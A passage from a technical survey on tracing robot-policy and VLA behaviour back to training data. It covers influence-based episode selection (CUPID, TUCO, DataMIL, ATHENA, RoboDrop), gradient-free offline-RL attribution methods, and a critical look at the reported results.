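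The transfer makes sense for faults that would harm any policy that copied them, such as trying to slide a box that will not slide. But the scores are computed from the small policy's weights and rollouts, so they do not trace the behaviour of $\pi_0$ and could not be used to find a failure specific to it, such as one caused by behaviour learned in pretraining. *ATHENA* (2026), which a later section covers, adapts the calculation to $\pi_0$ directly.

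### Choosing simulated episodes for a real robot

TUCO, the method developed by Zhu and colleagues, tries to avoid the redundant choices that come from scoring episodes separately. It uses more of the information that CUPID computes along the way. For each episode $i$, it keeps a list $\mathbf{x}_i$ of the episode's influence on each rollout, and splits the list into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = u_i\,\hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{z}_i$$

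Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the vector of returns, scaled to unit length. Ranking episodes by $u_i$ gives the same order as CUPID's score, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the remainder.

Suppose three episodes have influences of (4, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) on three successful rollouts. Each list adds up to 6, so CUPID ranks the episodes equally. Subtracting each list's mean, 2, leaves remainders of (2, −1, −1) for the first two episodes and (−1, 2, −1) for the third. Once TUCO has chosen the first episode, it ranks the third above the second, because the third supports a different rollout. TUCO picks episodes one at a time by a combination of score and added variety, and considers only those with a positive score unless there are too few.

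The measure of variety treats exactly opposite remainders as duplicates. With only two successful rollouts, episodes with influences of (3, 1) and (1, 3) would count as redundant even though each supports a different rollout. This should matter less with ten rollouts, because remainders can then differ in many more directions.

Zhu and colleagues used TUCO to choose simulated episodes for training a real Franka arm. Each of the three tasks had ten successful real episodes and 1,200 simulated ones, of which each selection method chose 600. The table shows success rates over 40 real trials per task. The Success Similarity baseline ranks episodes by how closely their states resemble those in successful rollouts.

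| Simulated episodes added to the ten real ones | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 by Success Similarity | 5.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| 600 by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

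A random half of the simulated data was no better on average than all of it, so the benefit came from which episodes the methods chose. CUPID's scores account for most of the improvement. TUCO's lead over CUPID was three trials out of 40 on Peg, four on StackCube and eight on CupCake. In a larger comparison between two simulators, TUCO's average lead was 2.1 percentage points, or 3.0 when the methods could choose at most a quarter of the episodes.

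Rollouts are not always so important for choosing episodes. FAKTUAL, which selects episodes for variety alone, without rollouts, matched TUCO on StackCube and CupCake. On Peg, however, the policy trained on FAKTUAL's selection succeeded in only 10% of trials.

All the rollouts used for scoring were successes, which ruled out Demo-SCORE. CUPID's formula still has a meaning in this case. If $P$ is the probability of success, the log-derivative step gives

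$$\nabla_\theta J = 2P\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\;\Big|\;\text{success}\Big]$$

The factor $2P$ is the same for every episode, so enough successful rollouts would rank the episodes in the same order as a full set of successes and failures. This holds only if the influence scores are exact and the sampled successes are representative of the policy's successes. Zhu and colleagues had ten rollouts per task and approximate scores, and they claim only that the scores measure support for the successes they observed.

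These rollouts also served as the ten real "demonstrations". An earlier policy, trained only in simulation, had produced them on the physical robot, and an operator had confirmed that they succeeded. An auditor who traced a habit of the final policy to one of these episodes would find no human demonstrator and would have to continue the search in the simulated data that trained the earlier policy.

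## Attribution for large models and large corpora

CUPID computes performance influence for single-task policies with about 24 million weights each. $\pi_0$ has 3.3 billion weights, and engineers often fine-tune it on many tasks at once. At four bytes per number, the gradient for one time step of its training data is about 13 gigabytes. *ATHENA*, which adapts CUPID's calculation to $\pi_0$, scores a set of 2,500 short episodes with about 560,500 time steps in total. Storing a gradient for every time step would take more than 7 petabytes, and the full Hessian would have about $10^{19}$ entries.

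In a large corpus, attribution scores from different tasks are not on the same scale, so filtering by a single ranking can keep nearly all the episodes for one task and almost none for another. Training also uses each example only a few times, so one example's effect on the finished policy is small and hard to separate from chance.

### Predicting performance from the training set

A datamodel is a simple model that predicts how a policy trained on any given subset of the data would perform. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, used datamodels to pick useful episodes from large robot collections. Their prediction is a sum of scores, one for each training example in the subset $\mathcal{D}'$:

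$$\hat f(\mathcal{D}') = \sum_{z_i\in\mathcal{D}'}\tau_i$$

The regression estimator finds the scores by brute force. It draws $m$ random subsets, trains a policy on each, measures the performance $M_j$ of each policy, and chooses the scores that best fit the results:

$$\min_{\tau}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(M_j - \sum_{z_i\in\mathcal{D}_j}\tau_i\Big)^2$$

An example gets a high score if policies trained with it tend to do better than policies trained without it. The method treats training as a black box, so it needs no gradients and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

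Random subsets also help with redundancy. If any one of ten near-identical episodes is enough to teach a habit, all ten score zero in a leave-one-out test. But a random subset sometimes contains only one of the ten. If each subset includes 10% of the data and the regression has a constant term, each copy's expected score is the chance that the other nine are missing, $0.9^9$ or about 0.39. With half of the data in each subset, the score would be only 0.002. Dass and colleagues used 10% subsets. But a policy trained on a tenth of the data may behave differently from the one under investigation.

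They trained 10,000 policies this way for Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. The policies were small networks that received the simulator's exact state instead of camera images, and each took about 23 seconds of GPU time to train. The same 10,000 policies served all 50 tasks, because only the performance measurement changed between tasks. For a VLA that takes 100 GPU-hours to fine-tune, 10,000 runs would take a million GPU-hours.

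### Differentiating through training

The metagradient estimator avoids most of this retraining. It gives each example a weight $w_i$ in the loss and computes how the final performance would change if that weight changed slightly. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the effect on the policy's weights builds up one training step at a time:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw_i} = (I-\eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dw_i} - \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

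The last term is the direct effect of example $i$ on the weights at step $t$. The first term carries forward the effects from earlier steps and shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards. If the weights were at a minimum of the loss, the derivative would converge to $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, which is the influence function. Computing the metagradient doesn't require training to reach a minimum or inverting a Hessian.

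Following the whole training run would take too much compute, so Dass and colleagues followed only the last 100 steps, out of 5,100 in their largest experiment. Near a minimum, 100 steps recover 99% of the full influence in a direction where $\eta H$ is 0.05, but only 10% where it is 0.001. The shortcut therefore underestimates changes in directions that the data barely constrain, much as damping does. To get steadier scores, they averaged over 20 or 30 runs with slightly different training sets.

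### A loss in place of rollouts

For both estimators, DataMIL measures a policy's performance by its average loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. Measuring the success rate would require rollouts for every policy, and the metagradient estimator cannot differentiate that rate.

Park and Levine found that loss can predict success poorly, so Dass and colleagues tested held-out loss as a substitute for actual success on four Meta-World tasks. They selected the top 10% of the data with a datamodel of each measure and trained a policy on each selection. Selecting by loss instead of actual success reduced the policy's success rate only slightly, and using metagradients reduced it a little more. On one task, policies trained on the selected data still succeeded seven times as often as a policy trained on all the data. Much of the full dataset was poor, which probably made the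 useful part easier to find.

The substitute also changes what the scores measure. They show which examples help the policy reproduce the target demonstrations. An engineer investigating a failure would need a different quantity, such as the log-probability of the action that went wrong.

To reduce noise, DataMIL scores groups of time steps instead of single ones. Suppose each step in a group of 100 has an effect of 1, and the estimates have independent errors of about 10. The total effect is 100 and the error in the total is also about 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ten times better than for a single step. Grouping loses detail, since a group that contains a good reach and a bad grasp gets one score for both. On LIBERO, groups of 15 consecutive steps worked better than groups of 30 or whole episodes. On Open X-Embodiment, where training uses each example less often, DataMIL scored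 whole episodes. A group can also be a whole task or an entire dataset, and Re-Mix sets its weights at the dataset level.

### Selecting episodes from Open X-Embodiment

The Meta-World data combined 4,000 expert episodes with about three times as many time steps from a reinforcement-learning agent that succeeded only 21% of the time. DataMIL's selections raised average success by 10% over the best baseline. On a task of lifting an object over a wall, searching for similar states found episodes of the right task but included many clumsy attempts. Searching for similar actions avoided most of the clumsy attempts but found episodes of the wrong tasks. DataMIL mostly selected expert episodes of the right task.

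On LIBERO the advantage was much smaller. Dass and colleagues selected 10% of 4,500 demonstrations to help with ten new tasks, each with five demonstrations of its own. Average success was 37.8% with DataMIL, 36.4% with the similarity search Behavior Retrieval, and 27.7% with all the data. DataMIL had the highest success rate on only two of the ten tasks. If the error ranges in the paper are standard deviations over the five runs, DataMIL's 1.4-point lead over Behavior Retrieval has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

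The real-robot tests drew on up to 24 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, none of which contained the test tasks. For each task, the researchers selected at most 1% of the data and trained a policy on that selection and 10 to 40 new demonstrations.

| Task | Trials | New demonstrations only | With random data | With best similarity search | With DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka-Ball | 14 | 21.4% | 35.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
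| Franka-Pouch | 17 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 41.2% | 70.6% |
| Tiago-Sink | 39 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Three DROID tasks | 32 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

No single row is conclusive, but when the trials are pooled, DataMIL succeeds in 63 of 102, compared with 44 for Flow Retrieval, the best baseline on average. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 32. Each result comes from one trained policy, so the interval doesn't include random variation between training runs.

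For Tiago-Sink, whose robot was missing from the older data, most of the selected episodes came from RT-1, BC-Z and Bridge. Dass and colleagues point out that these datasets also show robots working at tables, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint. However, they are also among the largest in the pool, so a random draw would favour them too. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), which describes a policy trained on a similar selection, lists 79,499 episodes for RT-1, 39,350 for BC-Z and 25,460 for Bridge.

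For Franka-Pouch, the five datasets that DataMIL drew on most were all recorded with a Franka arm. Most Franka datasets are small, so dataset size cannot explain the selection. Flow Retrieval took most of its data from BC-Z, which uses a different robot.

The episodes that DataMIL ranked highest and lowest often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. This is probably because similar scenes can require different actions, which makes a similar-looking episode with the wrong action especially harmful. An engineer who searches only for similar-looking episodes could therefore find both the most helpful and the most harmful ones.

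Scoring 300,000 episodes took three to four days on four A100 GPUs, or roughly 290 to 380 GPU-hours. The policy was a small version of Octo, an open robot model. It started from released weights already trained on these datasets, so the scores measure the effect of training on an episode again, not how Octo would behave if it had never seen the episode.

### Making influence functions affordable for $\pi_0$

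ATHENA keeps CUPID's formula but computes its parts more cheaply. Most of a VLA's weights are in linear layers, and the gradient of such a layer for one training example is a product of two vectors, $\delta x^\top$. Here $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal that training passes back to it. *ATHENA* shortens each vector with a random projection before multiplying them:

$$\bar g = (P_{\text{out}}^\top\delta)\,(P_{\text{in}}^\top x)^\top$$

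The gradient of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million entries, and projecting it directly to 4,096 numbers takes about 4.3 billion multiplications. Shortening the input vector and the output-gradient vector to 64 numbers each takes about 131,000 multiplications. Their outer product then gives $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers, without the computer having to build the full gradient.

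As in TRAK, the projected gradients form a matrix $G$, and $G^\top G$ stands in for the Hessian. ATHENA approximates $G$ by its $r$ strongest directions, so inverting the Hessian reduces to dividing by $r$ numbers. If $\tilde\phi$ is a projected gradient expressed in those directions, the influence of training step $i$ on a rollout step $z'$ is

$$\tilde\phi(z')^\top(\Sigma_r^2+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\tilde\phi_i$$

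where $\Sigma_r^2$ contains the strengths of the directions and $\lambda$ is the damping. The table shows the computing time for 50 tasks, in GPU-hours.

| Stage | Without acceleration | ATHENA |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and projecting gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| Approximating the inverse Hessian | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8,054.6 | 25.7 |

Nearly all the saving comes from the gradient calculation. Even with the original Hessian calculation, the total would fall to 73.2 GPU-hours. Full gradients filled the GPU's memory, so the slow version processed one time step at a time and took about 51 seconds for each. A better-written baseline would probably narrow the 313-fold gap.

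Dropping the weaker directions may lose information that matters for tracing. Suppose a common direction has a strength of 1,000, a rare one has a strength of 1, and the damping is 1. The full calculation divides by 1,001 in the common direction and by 2 in the rare one, so a movement along the rare one can have a large influence. The approximation sets that influence to zero if the rare direction is not among the $r$ strongest. The paper's ablation reports the time saved but does not compare the approximate ranking with the full one.

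ATHENA replaces the log-probability of a rollout action with the average squared size of the velocity that the policy predicts. This is the flow-matching counterpart of the substitute that CUPID uses for diffusion policies, and it has the same weakness.

### Balancing fifty tasks

An episode can help its own task and harm others. *ATHENA* therefore adds up each episode's influence on rollouts of its own task and, separately, on rollouts of all the other tasks. It converts each total to a rank and rescales the ranks so that the best episodes get values close to 1 and the worst close to 0. An episode's final score is the product of its two rescaled ranks.

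If an episode scores 0.9 on its own task and 0.2 on the others, its final score is 0.18. One that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25 and ranks higher. Multiplying the two scores therefore favours episodes that are moderately useful everywhere over those that are essential to one task but unhelpful elsewhere. To trace a particular failure, an engineer would look at the separate influences on that rollout instead.

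Combining the ranks did prevent a serious imbalance. In a test with six real tasks and 120 demonstrations each, a single overall ranking kept 115 demonstrations of picking up fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA's combined score kept a similar number for every task.

### How firm the improvements are

The simulated test used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and 9.34 hours of demonstrations. Across ordinary and randomised scenes, $\pi_0$ succeeded in an average of 30.33% of rollouts when trained on the half of the data that ATHENA selected, and 29.43% when trained on all of it. The paper also describes this as a cumulative gain of 45 points, which is the average gain of 0.9 points added up over the 50 tasks.

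The success rate fluctuated as the researchers removed more data. It was 31.2% without the lowest-ranked tenth, 28.4% without the lowest quarter and 30.3% without the lowest half. Swings of that size suggest that the 0.9-point difference could be due to chance. The result does support the weaker claim that half of the demonstrations were enough to match the full set.

The same selections seemed to help $\pi_{0.5}$ much more, raising its average success rate from 41.3% to 48.8% with half the data. But the policy trained on the full set has some odd results. It rang a bell in 6% of ordinary scenes and 85% of randomised ones, although the randomised scenes are meant to be harder. A fault in that training run or its evaluation could have made the selected data look better than it was.

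On a real two-armed robot, each policy had 25 trials on each of six tasks:

| Training data | Success over 150 trials |
|---|---|
| All 720 demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two-thirds, selected by ATHENA | 68.0% |
| Two-thirds, selected at random | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds, shortest demonstrations | 47.3% |

The 8-point gain over the full set comes from 102 successes compared with 90. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19 points, and if the two policies were equally good, about 15% of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large. The 18-point lead over random selection is better supported, with an interval of about 7 to 29 points. ATHENA's ranking therefore probably contains useful information, but 150 trials are too few to show that discarding a third of the demonstrations improves the robot. These intervals again ignore differences between training runs.

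In one task, which resembled CUPID's Bookshelf experiment, the robot had to move a box under a shelf, dragging it if the way was clear and lifting it if there was an obstacle. Half of the demonstrations showed dragging in a scene with a dark tablecloth and some irrelevant objects. Only a sixth showed the irrelevant objects and an obstacle together, with the robot correctly lifting the box. Selecting data with ATHENA for this task alone increased the influence of that small group, and success rose from 52% to 74%. The ATHENA paper attributes the original failures to the misleading background, although a change in the overall mix of motions could also explain the improvement, as in Bookshelf.

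### Scoring episodes while the policy trains

Another way to save computation is to score each example when training uses it. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a VLA for one pass through the data and compared each time step's gradient, as it was computed, with gradients from a few trusted demonstrations that had a similar instruction and camera image. An episode's score is the cosine similarity between these gradients, averaged over its time steps. Because training shuffles the time steps, each episode's average reflects many stages of learning.

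Unlike CUPID, RoboDrop can decide how many episodes to remove. It checks whether the scores form one group or two, and keeps every episode if there is only one. On real robots, training on the remaining episodes raised average success from 35.0% to 67.5%. Like QoQ, RoboDrop measures agreement between gradients, not the effect of deleting an episode and retraining.

### From fine-tuning data to pretraining data

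ATHENA and RoboDrop score the data used to adapt a VLA, which is a tiny part of the data the model has learned from. The table compares scored datasets to some pretraining corpora. Kadam and Parsa give the figures for OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and LingBot-VLA, and *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) describes the largest collection by number of episodes.

| Data | Episodes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ATHENA, real robot | 720 | 6.9 |
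| ATHENA, simulation | 2,500 | 9.34 |
| DataMIL, Open X-Embodiment | 300,000 | Not given |
| OpenVLA pretraining | 970,000 | Not given |
| *One Policy, Many Embodiments* | 1,020,672 | 6,374 |
| $\pi_0$ pretraining | Not given | About 10,000 |
| LingBot-VLA pretraining | Not given | About 20,000 |

ATHENA's simulated data amounts to less than 0.1% of the hours of data used to train $\pi_0$. DataMIL is much closer to $\pi_0$ in number of episodes, but it used a small policy that had already been trained on DataMIL's episodes.

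Compute may no longer be the main obstacle to attribution on large corpora. ATHENA took about 2.75 GPU-hours for each hour of demonstrations. At that rate, 10,000 hours of demonstrations would take about 27,500 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 1,000 GPUs. Without the acceleration, they would take about 8.6 million GPU-hours. A company that pretrains large VLAs could probably supply 27,500 GPU-hours, but nobody has shown that the scores would be accurate at that scale.

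No study published by early October 2026 appears to have traced a VLA's behaviour to individual episodes in its pretraining corpus. *ATHENA* leaves the problem to future work and warns that influence estimates from fine-tuning may not apply to pretraining.

The nearest work on a specific behaviour is *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). The researchers found a feature inside a robot model that activates when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They used this feature to find similar moments in DROID, masked those moments in training, and measured how long the new policy took to reopen a gripper that someone had closed too early. This links a kind of behaviour to a set of moments in a large corpus but does not estimate the effect of each episode.

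In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining data using 5,000 simulated demonstrations. They scored each one by how steadily it progressed towards the goal, then weighted, filtered or labelled the data accordingly. These scores come from the recordings alone, so they cannot show which episodes caused a behaviour.

Their results do show how small the effect of one episode can be. After fine-tuning on the target tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 57.4% of trials if it had first trained on the 5,000 demonstrations and in 8.8% if it had not. Spread evenly, the gain is about 0.01 percentage points per episode. With the 1,200 trials they used, the standard error of a success rate is about 1.4 points, nearly 150 times the gain per episode. The effect of removing one typical episode and retraining would therefore be too small to detect, and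 researchers would have to check attribution scores by removing large groups of episodes.

Fine-tuning also weakens the effect of pretraining episodes. In the metagradient formula, a pretraining episode affects the final policy only through the weights at which fine-tuning starts. Each fine-tuning step then multiplies that effect by $1-\eta H$, where $H$ is now the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. After 50,000 steps, the number used for ATHENA, less than 1% of the original effect remains in a direction with $\eta H = 0.0001$, and about 61% remains in one with $\eta H = 0.00001$. By this estimate, pretraining episodes mainly influence behaviour that the fine-tuning demonstrations hardly constrain, such as how the robot reacts to an object or an accident that none of them shows.

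Some pretraining examples contain no robot actions. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that developers choose the training objective for each data source based on the labels it has. In *One Policy, Many Embodiments*, only about 4% of the hours come from real robots, and the rest are simulated episodes and videos of human hands. A complete attribution method would have to compare the influence of a robot demonstration with that of a video clip or a captioned image, each of which changes the weights through a different loss.

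## Tracing without gradients

Most of the tracing methods described so far need the policy's weights and a gradient for every training step. Engineers can avoid gradients by removing whole groups of similar episodes and retraining the policy, by building a policy that computes each action from stored examples, or by testing whether a finished policy was trained on a particular dataset without inspecting its internals.

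Researchers have tried these approaches mostly in offline reinforcement learning (offline RL). Like behaviour cloning, offline RL trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes, called trajectories. It also uses recorded rewards to estimate which actions lead to better outcomes, so the policy can learn what to avoid from episodes that end badly. *TREX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining agents with several objectives, notes that explanations in offline RL usually refer to trajectories because an agent's decision results from a sequence of past experiences.

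### Retraining without a cluster

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, attribute a decision to the group of similar episodes whose absence changes it. Testing every possible group would take far too many training runs, so they form the groups first:

1. Run each episode's observations, actions and rewards through a sequence model and average the outputs to get one list of numbers, an embedding.
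2. Group the embeddings with X-means, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Compute one embedding for the whole dataset and one for the dataset without each cluster.
4. Retrain the policy without each cluster, keeping the initial weights and all other settings the same.
5. In the state under investigation, compare each retrained policy's action with the original one.

Let $\pi$ be the original policy, $\pi_j$ the policy trained without cluster $j$, and $e$ and $e_j$ the matching dataset embeddings. The method attributes the decision in state $s$ to cluster $c(s)$:

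$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\, d\big(\pi(s),\pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c(s) = \arg\min_{k\in K(s)} W(e,e_k)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between actions and $W$ a distance between dataset embeddings. The first step finds the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, the second step picks the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

Removing whole clusters helps with redundancy, because ten near-identical episodes will probably fall in the same cluster and be removed together. DataMIL groups time steps for a related reason, to make small effects easier to measure. But the clusters are based on resemblance, so in the invented example of a robot that pauses above mugs because of twenty sponge episodes, this method would find the cause only if most of the twenty were in the same cluster. If they were spread among other kitchen tasks, the robot might still pause after any one cluster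 was removed.

This method trains one policy per cluster, so ten clusters take ten training runs, a thousandth of the number that DataMIL's regression estimator used for Meta-World. Tracing another decision only requires running the policies already trained.

### What the cluster results support

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a small grid maze with goals and lava (60 episodes, 10 clusters), the Atari submarine game Seaquest (717 episodes, 8 clusters) and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (1,000 episodes, 10 clusters). Before clustering, they cut the Seaquest episodes into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah episodes into 25-step pieces.

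The table gives their Seaquest results, sorted by how much each removal changed the dataset embedding. The value estimate is the long-term return from the start of the game, as predicted during a policy's training.

| Cluster removed | Change in dataset embedding | Actions changed | Value estimate | Decisions attributed to cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.0 | |
| 5 | 0.20 | 93% | 87.3 | 31% |
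| 7 | 0.31 | 92% | 89.2 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 92% | 50.9 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 90% | 58.2 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 92% | 70.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 57.6 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 92% | 66.7 | 4% |

Whichever cluster the researchers removed, the retrained policy chose a different action from the original at least 90% of the time. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two policies choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time. The retrained policies differed from the original almost as much as random ones would. Deshmukh and colleagues report no control, such as removing a random group of episodes, so the changes may come from unstable training and have little to do with the missing cluster.

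The attributions also closely follow the change in the dataset embedding, which anyone can compute without training a policy. Removing cluster 3 cut the value estimate from 86.0 to 3.0 and changed the most actions, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to it. When Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different training algorithm, clusters 5 and 7 again ranked highest, which they take as a sign of reliability. But both analyses use the same dataset embeddings, so some agreement was inevitable. The rates of changed actions in the two analyses are also identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters, which suggests a copying error.

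The maze results are easier to interpret. Removing a cluster changed the action in only 2% to 14% of cases, and the method attributed every decision to three of the ten clusters. The procedure as written can still mislead, because if no removal changes the action, all the clusters tie at zero and the method selects one anyway.

Deshmukh and colleagues show people three episodes from the chosen cluster, which they select by how closely the episodes match the situation at hand. The retraining provides evidence about the cluster as a whole, but not about these three episodes.

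They also asked ten people who knew the maze well to choose the episode that best explained an action. On average, the participants picked the method's episode over a random one or one from another cluster 70% of the time. In a second task, the participants rated one of the method's episodes no higher than random ones. This kind of study measures whether an explanation seems plausible, and an episode can seem plausible because it passes through the same part of the maze as the action.

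### The reproducibility study

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *‘Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories’*, tried to reproduce the work. The original code covered only part of the maze experiment, so they rebuilt the rest. They tested four claims in the maze, Seaquest, HalfCheetah and two more Atari games, Breakout and Q*Bert.

| Claim | Original evidence | Outcome of the reproduction |
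|---|---|---|
| Training on fewer episodes lowers the value estimate | Estimates after removing each cluster | Held in part |
| Episodes in a cluster share a high-level pattern | Inspection of example episodes | Held in part |
| Episodes far from a state can influence the decision there | Maze examples | Held in part |
| People can identify the episodes behind a decision | Study with ten people | Not supported |

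The original tables already contain exceptions to the first claim. Removing cluster 5 or 7 raised the Seaquest estimate, and removing any one of three clusters raised the HalfCheetah estimate. These exceptions don't necessarily count against the method, because removing bad play can improve a policy. Deshmukh and colleagues describe one of the two Seaquest clusters as the submarine bursting after a collision.

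Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a quantitative measure for the third claim, since the original evidence was mainly pictures. They considered the human study too limited to support the fourth claim. They also point out that the method assigns each decision to a single cluster. A grasp that depends equally on two groups of demonstrations will therefore appear to come from one of them.

### Splitting episodes into behaviours

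In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue that attributing an action to a long trajectory is too vague when the trajectory mixes several behaviours. One episode of Seaquest, for example, may show the submarine diving, shooting at enemies and surfacing for oxygen. Cutting episodes every 25 or 30 steps, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, partly solves this problem, but a cut can fall in the middle of a manoeuvre.

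Rishav and colleagues instead look for natural boundaries between behaviours. A neural network reads sequences of up to 60 steps and gives each step one of 16 codes for a simple maze, or one of 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. It learns codes that help it predict the states that follow. The researchers then link the codes in a graph and split it into clusters, each representing a behaviour. A change of cluster within an episode marks the start of a new behaviour.

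The published formula for the links between codes $c_i$ and $c_j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i\to c_j) + \lambda\,\|c_i-c_j\|^2$$

where the count is how often one code follows the other. Rishav and colleagues intend the second term to group similar codes, but as printed it does the opposite, because it grows with distance. With $\lambda=0.4$, two codes at a squared distance of 4 that never follow each other get a link of 1.6. Two almost identical codes with a transition frequency of 0.5 get about 0.5. The code may use a different formula, so anyone applying the method should check.

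The method found 10 behaviours in Seaquest, 10 in HalfCheetah and 12 in the maze. Some have clear meanings, such as "filling oxygen" or "crossing lava". Others overlap, and three Seaquest clusters share the label "exploration variety". Rishav and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to make the clusters easy for people to interpret, so the neat labels are partly a result of tuning.

To trace an action, they train a separate behaviour-cloning model $M_k$ on the segments of each behaviour. They attribute the policy's action $a$ in state $s$ to the model that predicts it best:

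$$k^* = \arg\min_k\,\|a - M_k(s)\|^2$$

For discrete actions, the method compares probabilities instead. It requires the training episodes and the policy's actions, but not the policy's weights. The result is the name of one behaviour.

This only tests resemblance, because it doesn't include retraining the policy without the chosen segments to see whether its behaviour changes. A model trained only on "moving left" segments will predict "left" almost anywhere, so the method will attribute most of the policy's left moves to those segments, even if the policy learned some of them from episodes about avoiding enemies. Rishav and colleagues report high accuracy without giving a figure, and it is unclear what they could measure accuracy against, since the true source of each action is unknown.

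Their segments could still improve the cluster-removal method. An engineer could delete every segment labelled as a hurried grasp, keep the careful reaching movements from the same episodes, and retrain. As with invalid frames, the training program would have to skip any chunk of actions that spans a deleted segment.

### Policies that act through stored examples

Another approach is to design the policy so that every decision comes with its sources. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) developed the Accountable Offline Controller (AOC), which keeps its training data and uses it at every step. They had medical decisions in mind, where a doctor may want to see which earlier patients a recommendation was based on.

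A version called Accountable Behavior Clone (ABC) imitates recorded actions without using rewards. A neural network turns the current observation and recent history into a short vector $b_t$, and does the same for every stored example. ABC then finds a small group of examples whose vectors surround $b_t$ as tightly as possible, and writes $b_t$ as a weighted average of them:

$$b_t = \sum_c w_c\,b_c, \qquad \pi(o_t,h_t) = \sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

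The weights $w_c$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, $a_c$ is the recorded action in example $c$, and $o_t$ and $h_t$ are the current observation and history. If each vector has $m$ numbers, at most $m+1$ examples are needed.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, and a robot's hand moved 2, 6 and 4 cm in three stored examples at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). A new situation at (1,1) has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the hand moves 3.5 cm. If the second example is deleted, (1,1) is not on the line between the remaining two. The closest point on that line is (0,1), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the hand moves 2.5 cm. The distance from (1,1) to (0,1) measures how far the policy has to extrapolate. This distance rose sharply when Sun and colleagues disturbed a simulated walking robot, so it can also be used to detect unfamiliar situations.

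AOC itself uses rewards. It samples candidate actions, usually 100, and estimates the value of each from the outcomes of the surrounding examples. It then chooses the action with the highest estimated value among those that need little extrapolation.

Sun and colleagues tested AOC in a maze with 250 stored episodes from each of four experts, none of whom had made the whole journey required of AOC. AOC combined their episodes, and its supporting examples switched from two of the experts to the other two as it passed the middle wall. The number of copies of one expert's episodes also affected the route. AOC took that expert's gate in 42 of 100 runs with the original data, 76 with four times as many of that expert's episodes, and 17 with only a quarter of them. It reached the goal in over 90% of runs at most of these settings.

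On records from more than 6,000 hospital patients, ABC also predicted whether doctors had used an oxygen device about as accurately as an ordinary neural network. If the supporting patients had received different treatments, a doctor could see that the case was borderline. A search for the nearest patients can miss this, because all the nearest ones may have received the same treatment.

These explanations are faithful in that the listed examples and weights do produce the action, but they cover only the last step of the calculation. The network that computes the vectors learned from all the stored data. Retraining it without the second example above would change every vector, and the new action might not be 2.5 cm.

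The method also cannot explain a policy that does not look up examples when it acts, such as an ordinary diffusion policy or VLA. For such a policy, a list of surrounding examples would show only what resembles the current situation. In a test on the walking robot, where sampling actions at random failed, Sun and colleagues had an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy propose actions and let AOC choose among them. They describe this as adding accountability to a black-box policy after training, but AOC's examples explain only the choice between proposals, not why the original policy made them. The combination also behaved differently from the original policy, with an average score of 277 compared with 209.

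The approach would be difficult to scale to robots. Finding the surrounding examples took up to ten seconds with 100 candidate actions, and Sun and colleagues designed AOC for tasks with few dimensions. ABC's averaging would also bring back the problem of blending two good routes into a bad one, which diffusion policies avoid.

### Testing whether a policy used a dataset

The owner of a dataset may suspect that a company trained a policy on it without permission. ORL-Auditor, which Du, Chen and colleagues described in 2023, tests whether an offline RL policy was trained on a given dataset. The owner needs the full dataset and a way to give the suspect policy chosen states and see its actions, but doesn't need the policy's weights or training code.

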